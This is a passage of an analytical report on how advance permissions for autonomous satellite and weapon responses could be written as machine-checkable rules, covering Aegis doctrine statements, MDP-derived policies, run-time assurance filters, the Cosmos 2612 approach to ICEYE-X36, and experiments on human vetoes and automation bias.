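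Deveraux argues that the debate pays too much attention to the last moments before a strike. People design the weapon, choose its mission and decide where and when to use it, so in his view a human is always in the loop. He finds that the directive covers development in detail but gives commanders little guidance on employment. He proposes to fill the gap with four requirements:

- **Certification** would require training for the people who plan for or use autonomous weapons, under one organisation responsible for the subject.
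- **Authority** would come from the ordinary planning of a lawful attack by a trained and certified staff. Deveraux warns against keeping the power to release weapons at unnecessarily high levels.
- **Restrictions** would include some general limits on targets and situations, but mostly a checklist that makes planners set limits for each mission.
- **Accountability** would require commanders to report and investigate unintended engagements, with a database of mishaps like the one for aviation safety.

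The Pentagon may already be creating an organisation that could take on the training. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command is due to reach initial operating capability by October 2027. The plan also called for guidance to the services on robotics career fields by 4 December 2026.

Deveraux's framework suits an advance permission in one respect, because both put the human decision before the event. His checklist could prompt the signer to fill in the trigger, limits and expiry for the coming week. The database could show which triggers had caused false responses elsewhere. That would be especially useful for satellites, because a single operator is unlikely to see enough real threats to learn from its own experience.

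The framework also depends almost entirely on planning, and the staff who sign a defensive permission have to describe an attack that someone else will design. Certification can make them more careful, but it gives them no information about the attacker's plan.

Deveraux treats defence against incoming missiles as a separate case, generally accepted as necessary, in which people and machines work as a team. Most of the policies above make a similar allowance. As a result, the systems with the least time for a human decision often face the fewest procedural checks, so their safety depends more on the quality of the rule.

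### The UN talks

Other countries have not agreed on such an allowance. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up lethal autonomous weapons in 2013, and according to Just Security, their expert group was still discussing definitions in 2025. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In November 2026, the parties decided to draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding.

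The expert group's 2025 draft described these weapons, in essence, as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. This description would cover defensive weapons, such as a ship's automatic gun, as well as offensive ones, such as a drone that hunts tanks. The gun's legality would therefore depend on the limits and exceptions that states attach. The description would not cover a satellite that only takes evasive action, because it engages no target.

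Negotiators could exempt defensive weapons, but they would have to define them by design or by use. In 2008, an American cruiser fired an interceptor at a failing satellite, using a system built to defend against ballistic missiles. An exemption based on design would have covered that interceptor even when the Navy aimed it at a satellite. An exemption based on use would require other states to know before the launch which target the crew or its software had chosen.

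## Engineering studies: turning a permission into conditions a machine can check

Engineers have to turn any exemption governments agree on into conditions a computer can evaluate in seconds. They can write the conditions by hand, assign penalties and probabilities and have a computer work out the best action in every situation, or train a controller by trial and error and add a simple filter to block forbidden actions. Each method requires someone to choose different numbers beforehand, and those numbers can go wrong in different ways.

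### Hand-written conditions

Aegis, the radar and missile system on American cruisers and destroyers, relies on hand-written conditions. The crew activates "doctrine statements", if-then rules that the computer applies to every object the radar tracks. The real limits are secret, but a statement against sea-skimming missiles might look like this, with invented numbers:

- IF the identity is "hostile" or "unknown"
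- AND the speed is above 250 metres per second
- AND the altitude is below 100 metres
- AND the range is under 25 kilometres
- AND the heading is within 10 degrees of the ship
- THEN engage.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew also chooses how much happens automatically. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares the shot and a person decides whether to fire. In Auto-Special mode, the ship fires at any track that meets the active statement unless someone stops it, so the statement acts as permission given in advance.

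A computer can check these limits almost instantly, so a ship keeps nearly all of the 19 seconds it has to respond to the faster sea-skimming missile. Officers can also read the statement, debate it, and replay recorded tracks to see which aircraft it would have caught.

Tracks near the limits cause problems. Suppose a track has to stay within all the limits for three seconds, so that one bad radar reading cannot cause a launch. A missile that weaves 15 degrees to either side of its course every eight seconds is within the 10-degree limit for less than two seconds at a time, so the ship would never fire at it. Widening the limit to 20 degrees would include the missile, but also about twice as many passing aircraft as before.

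An aircraft's identity comes from radio replies, flight plans and operator entries, because radar cannot measure it. No later check catches a wrong entry. In 1988, the crew of an Aegis cruiser misidentified an airliner and shot it down.

The Aegis example only covers when to start. *Mission Planning on Autonomous Avoidance for Spacecraft Confronting Orbital Debris* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives each of a satellite's actions conditions that must hold at the start, at the end and throughout. The conditions that must hold throughout matter for a long burn. If a missile breaks up 40 seconds into a 200-second dodge, a satellite that only checks conditions at the start will burn for another 160 seconds and waste four-fifths of the fuel. Requiring the missile to stay on course throughout would prevent this, but a brief loss of radar contact could then cancel the dodge unless the rule specifies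 how long a gap the satellite may ignore.

The planner also lets the satellite keep photographing the Earth while its other sensors identify the debris. The satellite interrupts this work only once it has chosen to manoeuvre, so a false alarm before then causes very little disruption.

### Policies computed from costs and probabilities

Aviation engineers had already found that hand-written rules have limits. TCAS, the system that instructs airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, uses a large set of rules that experts wrote and then patched over many years. For its successor, ACAS X, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had a computer derive the instructions from a Markov decision process.

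A Markov decision process has four parts: the possible states, the available actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the penalty for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state, not on earlier ones. In ACAS X, the state includes the difference in height between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they pass each other and the instruction already in force. A near-collision carries a very large penalty, while alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier instruction carries a small one.

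The computer works backwards. It knows the cost of every state at the moment the aircraft pass. For one second earlier, it picks the action with the lowest immediate cost plus the average cost of whatever may follow:

V(s) = minimum over a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

Here s is the present state, a is an action and s′ is a possible next state. Repeating the step fills a table long before take-off, so in flight the aircraft only has to look up the answer.

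A satellite's choice between burning and checking again has the same structure. Take the earlier figures, in which a burn costs 20, the satellite is worth 1,000, and each check lets through 95 per cent of real attacks and 10 per cent of harmless events. Suppose there are three opportunities to burn, with a check between each, and that a later burn does less good. If the probability of attack is treated as part of the state, working backwards gives these thresholds:

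| Opportunity | Reduction in the chance of a hit | Burn if the probability of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 11.8 per cent |
| Second | 0.7 | 2.9 per cent |
| Last | 0.1 | 20 per cent |

Few people writing the rule by hand would choose thresholds of 12, 3 and 20. The threshold is 12 at the first opportunity because there is still time for another check, so waiting is better unless the evidence is already strong. It falls to 3 at the second, where weak evidence is enough because waiting would ruin the dodge. The last threshold, 20, is the one given earlier for a poor dodge. A single fixed threshold, like the one in the simpler model, cannot reproduce these changes.

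The drawback is that nobody can read the full table, which may have millions of entries. An officer can disagree with a condition such as "heading within 10 degrees", but the person who signs the permission for a table would in effect be approving the penalties and probabilities behind it, and would have to trust that sensible responses follow from them.

In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues published a formal check of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. They wrote equations for the two aircraft, assuming that the pilot obeys within a certain delay and that the other aircraft holds its course. They used these to derive the exact conditions under which each instruction keeps the aircraft apart, and proved the result with theorem-proving software. When they compared these conditions with ACAS X's actual table of instructions, they found cases in which the instruction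 could lead to a near-collision.

A table that is best on average can still contain such cases. The calculation weighs each outcome by its probability, so the table may allow a collision in a very rare geometry if that avoids many unnecessary alerts elsewhere. The calculation also covers only a grid of states, and the aircraft has to interpolate between them. The proof assumes that the intruder flies straight. A homing interceptor does not, so an equivalent proof for a satellite would need an assumption about how hard the interceptor can turn, which its owner keeps secret.

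Size is another constraint. The table for the drone version of ACAS X took up about two gigabytes, so engineers tried compressing it into 45 small neural networks. Guy Katz and colleagues checked the networks in 2017 with a program called Reluplex. They proved that the networks had some of the properties they tested for and found inputs that violated others.

*Markov Decision Processes for Satellite Maneuver Planning and Collision Avoidance* (Kuhl, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a tree search with simple fixed rules in 90,000 simulated encounters between a satellite and a piece of debris. Tracking data arrived every eight hours for three days, and the satellite could move or wait each time. The fixed rules let it move only after a set cutoff. The tree search tried out 200 random futures before each choice, looking either all the way to the encounter or only to the last update before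 it. Fuel use is given as the average change in velocity, in the study's units.

| Method | Fuel when the risk would have faded anyway | Fuel when a move was necessary | Dangerous encounters resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move at the first warning, 72 hours ahead | 0.01109 | 0.01173 | 100 per cent |
| Wait until 24 hours ahead | 0.01471 | 0.01844 | 98.9 per cent |
| Wait until 8 hours ahead | 0.01842 | 0.03656 | 93.9 per cent |
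| Search to the encounter | 0.01095 | 0.01182 | 99.9 per cent |
| Search to the last update | 0.01043 | 0.01546 | 98.2 per cent |

The crude rule "move at the first warning" did almost as well as the search. If 95 per cent of warnings would have faded without a move, the shorter search would save about 4 per cent of the fuel but leave nearly one dangerous encounter in 50 unresolved. A simple rule with a bad cutoff used three times as much fuel in the encounters that required a move. The calculation was therefore most useful for setting the simple rule's cutoff. Kuhl and colleagues note that the advantage of moving early depends on their assumptions about how tracking improves. Debris also doesn't react, and each of the study's eight-hour steps is much longer than a missile's whole flight.

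*Spacecraft Autonomous Decision-Planning for Collision Avoidance* (Bourriez, Loizeau and Abdin, 2023) describes a controller for a satellite that has only noisy measurements of the debris's position. The controller chooses a thrust from the history of those measurements, not just the latest one, with penalties for collision risk, fuel use and straying from its orbit. Real collisions are too rare to learn from, so the study uses a simulator that deliberately steers debris into the satellite. A developer could do the same for missiles, but would have to invent the attacker's behaviour as well as the defence against it.

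### A learned controller behind a filter

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Air Force Research Laboratory's STARS project gave a neural network control of a satellite without requiring anyone to trust the network. The network learned in simulation, through rewards for good behaviour, to fly around another spacecraft and inspect it. Each of its commands then went through run-time assurance, a simpler program that either passes the command on or changes it to keep the satellite within set limits.

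The designers express each limit as a quantity h that is zero or more while the satellite is safe. For a minimum separation of one kilometre, h is the present distance minus 1,000 metres. The filter picks the command closest to what the network wanted, provided that h does not fall too fast:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

If α is 0.01 per second, a satellite may approach at up to 20 metres per second when it is three kilometres away, but at no more than 1 metre per second when it is 1.1 kilometres away. Limits that do not fit this form, such as total fuel use, require a cruder filter that switches to a backup controller when the network's plan would break them.

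STARS enforced 14 limits at once, including not colliding, slowing down near another spacecraft, keeping sensitive instruments away from the Sun, holding an attitude that lets the antenna reach the ground, and staying on a path that would remain safe if the thrusters failed. These limits suit an inspection, but a satellite escaping a missile might have to break the antenna limit to point its thruster the right way. The prototype interface lets an operator rank the limits, adjust them or turn some off. An advance permission would have to contain that ranking already, because the operator won't have time to set it while the missile is climbing.

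The closest permitted command can also be a poor substitute for the manoeuvre the satellite needs. If it must change its velocity by 14 metres per second to escape and the permission allows only 10, the filter will send 10. The satellite will then use most of the fuel the full manoeuvre would need and may still be hit. For evasion, it would be better for the filter to choose from complete, tested manoeuvres, with staying on the current orbit as one of the options.

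The training experiments also showed that networks trained with the filter came to depend on it in risky situations unless the reward penalised each intervention. Hobbs and colleagues also worked with Stanford researchers to verify a network directly. For a simplified two-dimensional docking task, they proved that the spacecraft would always dock, and never too fast. The method could not yet handle large networks or complicated motion, so the filter remained necessary.

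Fourteen limits are much easier for a signer to read than a neural network is. But the limits constrain only the satellite's response. If a false radar track starts a manoeuvre, the filter will produce a needless burn that complies with all 14. STARS tested its controllers in simulations and laboratories, on a hypothetical mission with no attacker, and left for later any tests of how well operators understood the interface.

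The same laboratory has funded software for the missing part, the Satellite Fusion, Inference and Response Engine (SaFIRE), which is meant to help a satellite protect itself. According to talksatellite's *Orbit Logic Advances Autonomy for Satellite Self Protection*, the contractor's decision engine tracks nearby objects, infers their behaviour, and then plans either an evasive manoeuvre or further observations. It can also request more data from other satellites or ground sensors. The company's underlying planning software has been in orbit since June 2021, which shows that it can run on a satellite but not that the threat assessment works. The announcement gives no rate of false responses or missed threats, both of which are likely to arise when the software infers behaviour.

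### One rule and five events

The permission for the climbing missile at the start looked reasonably precise. Written for a computer, it becomes a rule to make one burn of up to 10 metres per second if:

1. an infrared warning satellite has detected a launch;
2. that satellite and a ground radar both hold the track;
3. the predicted path passes within 20 kilometres of this satellite, with at least 90 per cent probability;
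4. no operator has announced a launch from that site at that time;
5. the permission has not expired and the satellite has not already used it.

In this version, conditions 2 and 3 might never hold at the same moment, in which case the satellite would never move. A warning satellite that tracks the engine's heat loses the missile when the engine stops, and the missile's path may not be predictable to within 20 kilometres until then. Changing "hold" to "have held since launch" fixes this. A person reading the original would have understood what it meant and probably never noticed the problem.

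The table runs the corrected rule on five events.

| Event | Result | Condition at fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A space launch goes up a day late, under an expired notice | Needless burn if the path looks close | 4 | Drop the condition |
| A state announces a missile test and attacks | No burn | 4 | Drop the condition |
| A missile hits a neighbour 50 kilometres ahead | No burn | 3 | Widen the distance |
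| An inspector satellite arrives over several weeks | No burn | 1 and 2 | Write a separate rule |
| Jamming blinds the radar | No burn | 2 | Accept one sensor |

Dropping condition 4 would cause very few needless burns if the path is accurate. Suppose a rocket climbs through the satellite's altitude at 1.5 kilometres per second, and the satellite is equally likely to be anywhere above the Earth. The chance that they pass within 20 kilometres of each other is about one in 100,000. With 300 launches a year, the satellite would average less than one needless burn every 300 years. The exemption for announced launches therefore has almost no benefit, and an attacker could exploit it.

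This accuracy requires waiting until the engine stops, which leaves the satellite at 240 kilometres too little time to dodge. For the satellite to act earlier, the rule must allow a less precise estimate of the path. The chance of a random match grows with the square of the distance allowed, so raising the limit from 20 to 500 kilometres would make one 625 times as likely, resulting in nearly two needless burns a year.

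The missile aimed at a neighbour shows why a rule that responds only to missiles heading for the satellite itself is too narrow. If the two satellites share an orbit, the one behind reaches the point of impact about seven seconds later, when pieces of the missile may still be there. Widening the limit to 100 kilometres would cover this case and still cause a needless burn only about once in 14 years. But both satellites would then burn at once, and one could move into the other's path unless somebody has assigned them different directions. An operator can do that within its own fleet, but not with a foreign satellite whose rule it has never seen.

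A rule for evading an inspector satellite needs its own trigger, such as the shortest time in which the inspector could reach its target. It also needs a different response, because a visitor that took weeks to match the target's orbit can follow it through a small burn. The rule would have to exempt refuelling craft and other invited visitors, and an exemption that depends on identity has the same problem as Aegis.

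When jamming disables the radar, accepting the infrared track alone keeps the satellite protected, but at the error rates given earlier, it raises false responses from one in a hundred harmless events to one in ten. Infrared tracking also ends when the engine stops burning, so the path is known less precisely and the distance limit has to be larger. A second radar far from the first would avoid both problems, but would add the cost of building it.

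After these repairs, the rule has perhaps a dozen yes-or-no conditions, which makes 4,096 combinations. A computer can simulate all of them in an afternoon. Specifying the right response to each is harder, because a person has to do it and many of the combinations are situations nobody has thought about, such as an inspector nearby, a jammed radar and an unannounced launch on the same morning.

Some of those combinations call for opposite responses. A satellite facing a laser should close its camera shutter, but one tracking an approaching object may need the camera open. Radio silence helps against a weapon that homes on transmissions, but it also prevents the satellite from receiving help with anything else. Separate rules for each threat can therefore give the satellite contradictory instructions, even if each rule is correct on its own.

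A weapon the rule's author never imagined may meet none of the conditions. For instance, the rule above would not cover a projectile released by another satellite, because there is no rocket launch. A broader trigger, such as "any object on a collision course", covers more such weapons but is suitable only for evasion.

### Cosmos 2612 and ICEYE-X36

Russia provided a real test of the inspector case in late May 2026, when four of its military satellites moved into the orbital plane of ICEYE-X36, a small commercial radar satellite in low orbit. The satellite's operator, the Finnish-founded company ICEYE, provides images to Ukraine's armed forces. RUSI's *Checkmate?* says the manoeuvre was costly and looked highly intentional. Meduza's *Four Russian military satellites came within 13 kilometers of a radar satellite* reports how close they came and compares their behaviour with that of inspector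 satellites that Russia and others have tested.

In the autumn, Cosmos 2612 came much closer, and on 16 October it was within a few kilometres of ICEYE-X36. The satellite watcher Marco Langbroek, quoted in *Russia's "Cat-and-Mouse" Maneuvers Near ICEYE Radar Satellite* (David, 2026), traced a series of burns from 30 September that matched its orbit to that of ICEYE-X36. On 15 October, Li (2026) warned in *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon* that Russia might be betting on a weak Western response to an attack.

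An engineer might use distance to trigger a manoeuvre. Novelly's *New image shows Russian approach of U.S. satellite* (2026) includes a commercial image with an estimated distance of 1.02 kilometres. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Cosmos-ICEYE Incident* (2026) notes that reports of the closest approach range from 26 to 500 metres. Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 2612 ⟷ ICEYE-X36* (2026) also gives the lowest figure, for 19 October. But America 2.0's *Space War Watch* (2026) cautions that public tracking data cannot resolve a gap below about two kilometres. With a one-kilometre limit, the choice of data source could have determined whether the satellite moved.

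Closing speed is no better. Orbital Radar lists it as 0.00 kilometres per second, which could be anything up to 5 metres per second before rounding. Waiting for a high closing speed would leave almost no time to respond, because a spacecraft 500 metres away that accelerated to 10 metres per second would arrive in 50 seconds.

A condition based on deliberate orbit matching is easier to measure. It would have been met in May, months before the closest approach, and no attack followed. A trigger based on any new burn nearby would have fired on 18 October, when Cosmos 2612 manoeuvred again. Langbroek thought that burn could mean the satellite was either leaving or preparing to come back.

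People with much better information than a satellite's computer also described the purpose of the Russian manoeuvres differently. The US government called them "threatening behavior" (Wilkins, 2026, *US Government Accuses Russian Spacecraft of "Threatening Behavior" and Orbital "Weapons Operations"*). An expert quoted in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft* (Wall, 2026) saw a demonstration of military prowess that Ukraine could not answer. In November, General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, treated them as a message about Russian capability (Harper, 2026, *Space Force chief*). These accounts may all be partly right, and the same burns can serve as a threat, a display or the first stage of an attack.

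The hardware may not settle the question either, because a spacecraft able to remove debris could also remove a working satellite, as CEPA's *Rogue Russia Menaces Humanity's Future in Outer Space* points out. Sources also disagree about who owned the satellite Russia approached. RUSI wrote in June that it did not belong to an American entity, while Novelly (2026), in *Russia nears U.S. satellite, raising alarm about intent*, called it US-owned. Whether a permission to defend "American satellites" applied would have depended on which source was correct.

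RUSI's analysis of the May approach gives interference with the satellite's data as the most likely motive, but also suggests that Russia might have wanted to frighten the operator into moving. A move would have used scarce fuel on ICEYE-X36, which weighs less than 100 kilograms, and shifted its coverage away from where Ukraine needed it. The satellite appears to have stayed where it was. No measurement available at the time could distinguish an attempt to provoke a move, which would have succeeded if the satellite had dodged automatically, from an attempt to destroy the satellite, which staying put would have made easier.

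### An opponent who knows the rule

An adversary could empty a satellite's tank in a few flybys by deliberately triggering its evasion rule. If the satellite carries enough fuel for 100 metres per second of velocity change over its lifetime, and each dodge uses 10 metres per second plus another 10 to return, five provocations would empty the tank. Launching missiles to do this would be prohibitively expensive, but a spacecraft already in a matching orbit can approach and retreat using only a few metres per second each time. A rule triggered by missiles is therefore much harder to abuse than one triggered by nearby satellites.

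The other method is to stay just outside the limit. If the satellite reacts at 20 kilometres, a weapon can wait at 21 indefinitely. Once ordered to attack, it could cover that distance in three and a half minutes at 100 metres per second.

Keeping the limit secret gives limited protection, because anyone with a good telescope or radar can see whether a satellite has moved. Each approach shows whether the limit is nearer or farther, so an opponent who knows only that it is between zero and 100 kilometres can halve the range each time and find it to within a kilometre in seven approaches. Secrecy also leaves well-meaning operators unable to avoid the trigger. CSIS analysts quoted by Harper instead want the United States and Europe to decide how they would respond to a hostile act in space and make that clear in advance. An owner could publish a distance at which it expects to be notified and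 still keep its sensors' weaknesses secret.

Randomisation is better against repeated probing. If the satellite draws a new limit between 10 and 30 kilometres every day, an adversary can no longer work out the limit from seven approaches on seven days. Los Angeles airport used the same idea in 2007, when it began to randomise police checkpoints with a program called ARMOR. Against a missile, it would be foolish to decide at random whether to dodge, but the direction can be random with almost no drawback, which makes it harder for an interceptor to aim ahead of the burn. A commander can still approve every possible outcome beforehand. The satellite has to record the random draw so that investigators can reconstruct why it turned in a particular direction.

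Graded responses reduce what a provocation achieves. America 2.0 rates the Russian approach on a scale of "low", "shadowing", "interference" and "attack", defined mostly by observable events rather than motive. A satellite could use similar steps. It would alert its operator and start recording when another spacecraft could arrive within a day. At two hours, it would prepare a burn while the operator contacted the other spacecraft's owner. It would move without asking only when the other spacecraft could arrive before people could respond.

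An opponent could still hold the satellite at the first step for months. If watching the opponent's satellite means turning a camera away from the ground, that alone might justify the approach. The rules must also let the satellite skip steps, because a missile would arrive before it had worked through them in order. Moving in a random direction suits missile threats. Even with these limits, grading is probably the best of the three replies for nearby satellites, since it saves the most resource-intensive response for when waiting becomes dangerous.

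### Writing rules of engagement in logic

Some researchers have tried to formalise the orders themselves. In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. It encodes the laws of war and the rules of engagement as logical constraints, some prohibiting an attack and some requiring one. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one requirement does. In a demonstration, a simulated drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because the rules protect cemeteries.

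That works because somebody can draw the edge of a cemetery on a map. No similar boundary exists for "demonstrated hostile intent".

Logic is still useful for finding contradictions. Suppose the rules are "burn if a missile will pass within 20 kilometres" and "never burn within 5 kilometres of another satellite". A solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of formulas, will quickly find that they conflict when a missile is approaching and another satellite is 4 kilometres away. It can also search for cases that no rule covers. A person then has to rank the rules, as the operators do in the STARS interface, but can do so weeks in advance.

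Language models can help translate requirements from English into logical formulas. nl2spec, a tool that Matthias Cosler and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a model to do this and shows which phrase became which part of the formula, so that the user can correct it piece by piece. For example, the order "Burn if the missile is within 20 kilometres or unidentified and the link is down" is ambiguous. It could mean that the satellite may move only when the link is down, or that a missile within 20 kilometres is enough by itself. A solver can compare the two translations and return a case in which they differ, such as an identified missile at 15 kilometres with the link working. The commander can then decide whether the satellite may move in that case, without having to read any logic.

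Translation is risky when a word has no agreed measure. A model translating "imminent" into a formula may set it at ten minutes, and that number will look as authoritative as the ones the commander chose. It would be safer for the tool to leave the value blank and prompt the user for it.

A model could also skip the formulas and judge hostile intent directly as events unfold. That would remove the main objection to a standard in Kaplow's sense, that people take too long to apply it, but it would no longer be possible to check every case beforehand. Testing the model's judgement would require examples of attacks on satellites, labelled with what the attacker intended, and there are none. An approach like that of Cosmos 2612 could go into the test set, but somebody would first have to decide whether the intent was hostile.

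## Experiments with human supervisors and war games

An automatic rule that might misjudge a threat is easier to accept if a person can stop it. Researchers have tested how well people step in to stop automated actions, mostly with simulated drones and airliners. No public experiment seems to have tested a satellite crew, and recent studies with military participants are rare.

### Approval and veto

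Under management by consent, a machine proposes an action and waits for approval, whereas under management by exception it acts unless somebody stops it. If the operator is distracted and does nothing, a machine that needs consent will not respond to a real threat, while one managed by exception will carry out a mistaken response.

The closest thing to a test of a veto over automatic weapons is a small experiment from about twenty years ago. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people (students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty personnel) each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. For three of them, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself under preset rules of engagement, which required a drone to be armed, at its assigned target and within its time window before it fired. Up to 30 seconds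 before each action, a box appeared that let the operator stop it. The other nine had less automation and gave the firing orders themselves.

Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by text message. The firing rules did not account for these messages, so the operator had to prevent the attack. Each person nominally had three chances to let such an attack go ahead in a busy half-hour session and two in a quiet one. The 12 people destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busy sessions (about one in five) and one in the quiet sessions (one in 24).

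The people with a veto scored best on questions about what was happening at the time, probably because they had less to do, but they destroyed more cancelled targets than people with the two middle levels of automation. Cummings and Mitchell suspect complacency, but people who did everything by hand also made more of these mistakes than the middle groups. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with only three people at each level, only a very large difference could have been.

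A rule requiring the computer to check a list of cancelled targets before firing would have prevented all eight errors, because nobody would have needed to read the message in time. A human veto is more useful when the person has information that engineers cannot easily give the computer.

Operators can also consent to an action without noticing a problem with it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either an instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were most likely to miss a badly executed instruction when the automation did more than they expected. A satellite operator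 could make the same mistake by approving an evasive manoeuvre without noticing that it also turns the antenna away from the ground station.

Pilots prefer consent, mainly because it keeps them in control. In *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, the preference shifted toward exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. The survey also found that automation had surprised 78.2 per cent of them. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, similarly recommend consent for weapons, to keep the operator engaged, except when there is almost no time left. They work for a contractor that designs such systems, and their recommendation is an opinion, not an experimental result.

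The experiments comparing the two arrangements don't show which is better. Cummings and Mitchell describe two earlier drone studies by Ruff and colleagues, in which consent had clear advantages over manual control but the results for exception were mixed. In their own experiment, the level closest to consent produced the worst performance when operators were busy. That version recommended schedule changes, and operators spent too much time trying to perfect the schedule, so the result is weak evidence about a single yes-or-no decision.

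A veto can also take time. The drones followed a schedule, so the computer could announce a shot 30 seconds ahead without delaying it. A defender has no such schedule for a missile, so waiting for a veto would delay the response. If the satellite at 240 kilometres waited 30 seconds, it would have only five seconds of its time budget left. A ship facing the faster sea-skimming missile would run out of time before the wait ended.

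An evading satellite can avoid this problem by starting its burn immediately and letting the operator stop it partway, whereas a ship's crew that has fired a missile can at best order it to destroy itself. After 30 seconds, the two-tonne satellite with a 100-newton thruster has changed its velocity by only 1.5 of the planned 10 metres per second, so stopping then still saves most of the fuel. The permission would have to allow cancellation during the burn, not just until ignition, and the link would have to work.

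### Knowing when to step in

Even an operator with plenty of time has to decide when to intervene. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this decision for a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would handle only exceptions. They gave working controllers, pilots and dispatchers imagined incidents, including communication failures, thunderstorms and loss of cabin pressure.

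The controllers found it hard to justify intervening early, while the aircraft might still resolve the problem themselves, and doing so added to their work. If they waited, they had to take over when the situation was already getting worse. A computer that flagged problems helped little, because it typically flagged them too early or too late. Dekker and Woods also recall that supervisors in automated steel plants in the 1970s often let faults get worse because they could not tell whether the automation was already correcting them.

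Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is trouble in the process itself, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the trouble will not cope. A missile on its way to a satellite is an anomaly. The supervisor needs to know whether the satellite's response will work, so the display should show the planned burn and the likely miss distance after the burn, as well as the missile's track.

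### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance warrants. People may follow its wrong advice, or fail to act because it raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. No real AI produced the advice, which was right or wrong at random.

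After advice from the supposed AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

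Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, though. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five. With only two possible answers, that is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The curve is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of who makes errors. Participants switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from time pressure.

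In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) provide the best recent military evidence. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following the AI's advice when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

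The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it said testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement. That is plausible, but the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians.

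Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, so the cadets together received advice in roughly 520 easier rounds. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although Kahn and colleagues describe it as covering only disagreements. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would then count as having rejected correct advice.

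These surveys probably overstate how well supervisors would do with a veto. A participant who did nothing kept their own answer, whereas a supervisor who does nothing lets the machine proceed. The advice was also wrong about half the time, while a good warning system would rarely be wrong. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate. The time limit applied to identifying the aircraft, so the surveys did not test whether people could reject bad advice within seconds.

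### How good a supervisor has to be

A supervisor can also do harm by stopping a response to a real attack. Let p be the probability that a real attack set off the rule. The supervisor stops a share s of false responses and, by mistake, a share m of responses to real attacks. With the costs used earlier, where C₀ is the cost of acting against something harmless and C₁ the cost of acting against a real attack, the veto helps on average when:

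(1 − p) × s × C₀ > p × m × (L × Δ − C₁)

The table assumes that the supervisor stops every false response, that the satellite is worth 1,000 and that the response reduces the chance of a hit by 0.8. Responding to a real attack costs 20.

| Response | Chance that the attack is real | Cost of a false response | Share of real responses the supervisor can wrongly stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive burn, two conditions met | 8 per cent | 20 | 28 per cent |
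| Evasive burn, three conditions met | 46 per cent | 20 | 3 per cent |
| Shot, three conditions met | 46 per cent | 500 | 75 per cent |

If the supervisor catches only half of the false responses, the figures in the last column halve. A supervisor would then be useful for a strict evasion rule only if they let through more than 98 per cent of responses to real attacks. Few people could do that with half a minute to assess an ambiguous track, so the satellite may well be safer if no one can veto its burns. Even a fairly poor supervisor is worth having for a shot, as long as there is time to use one.

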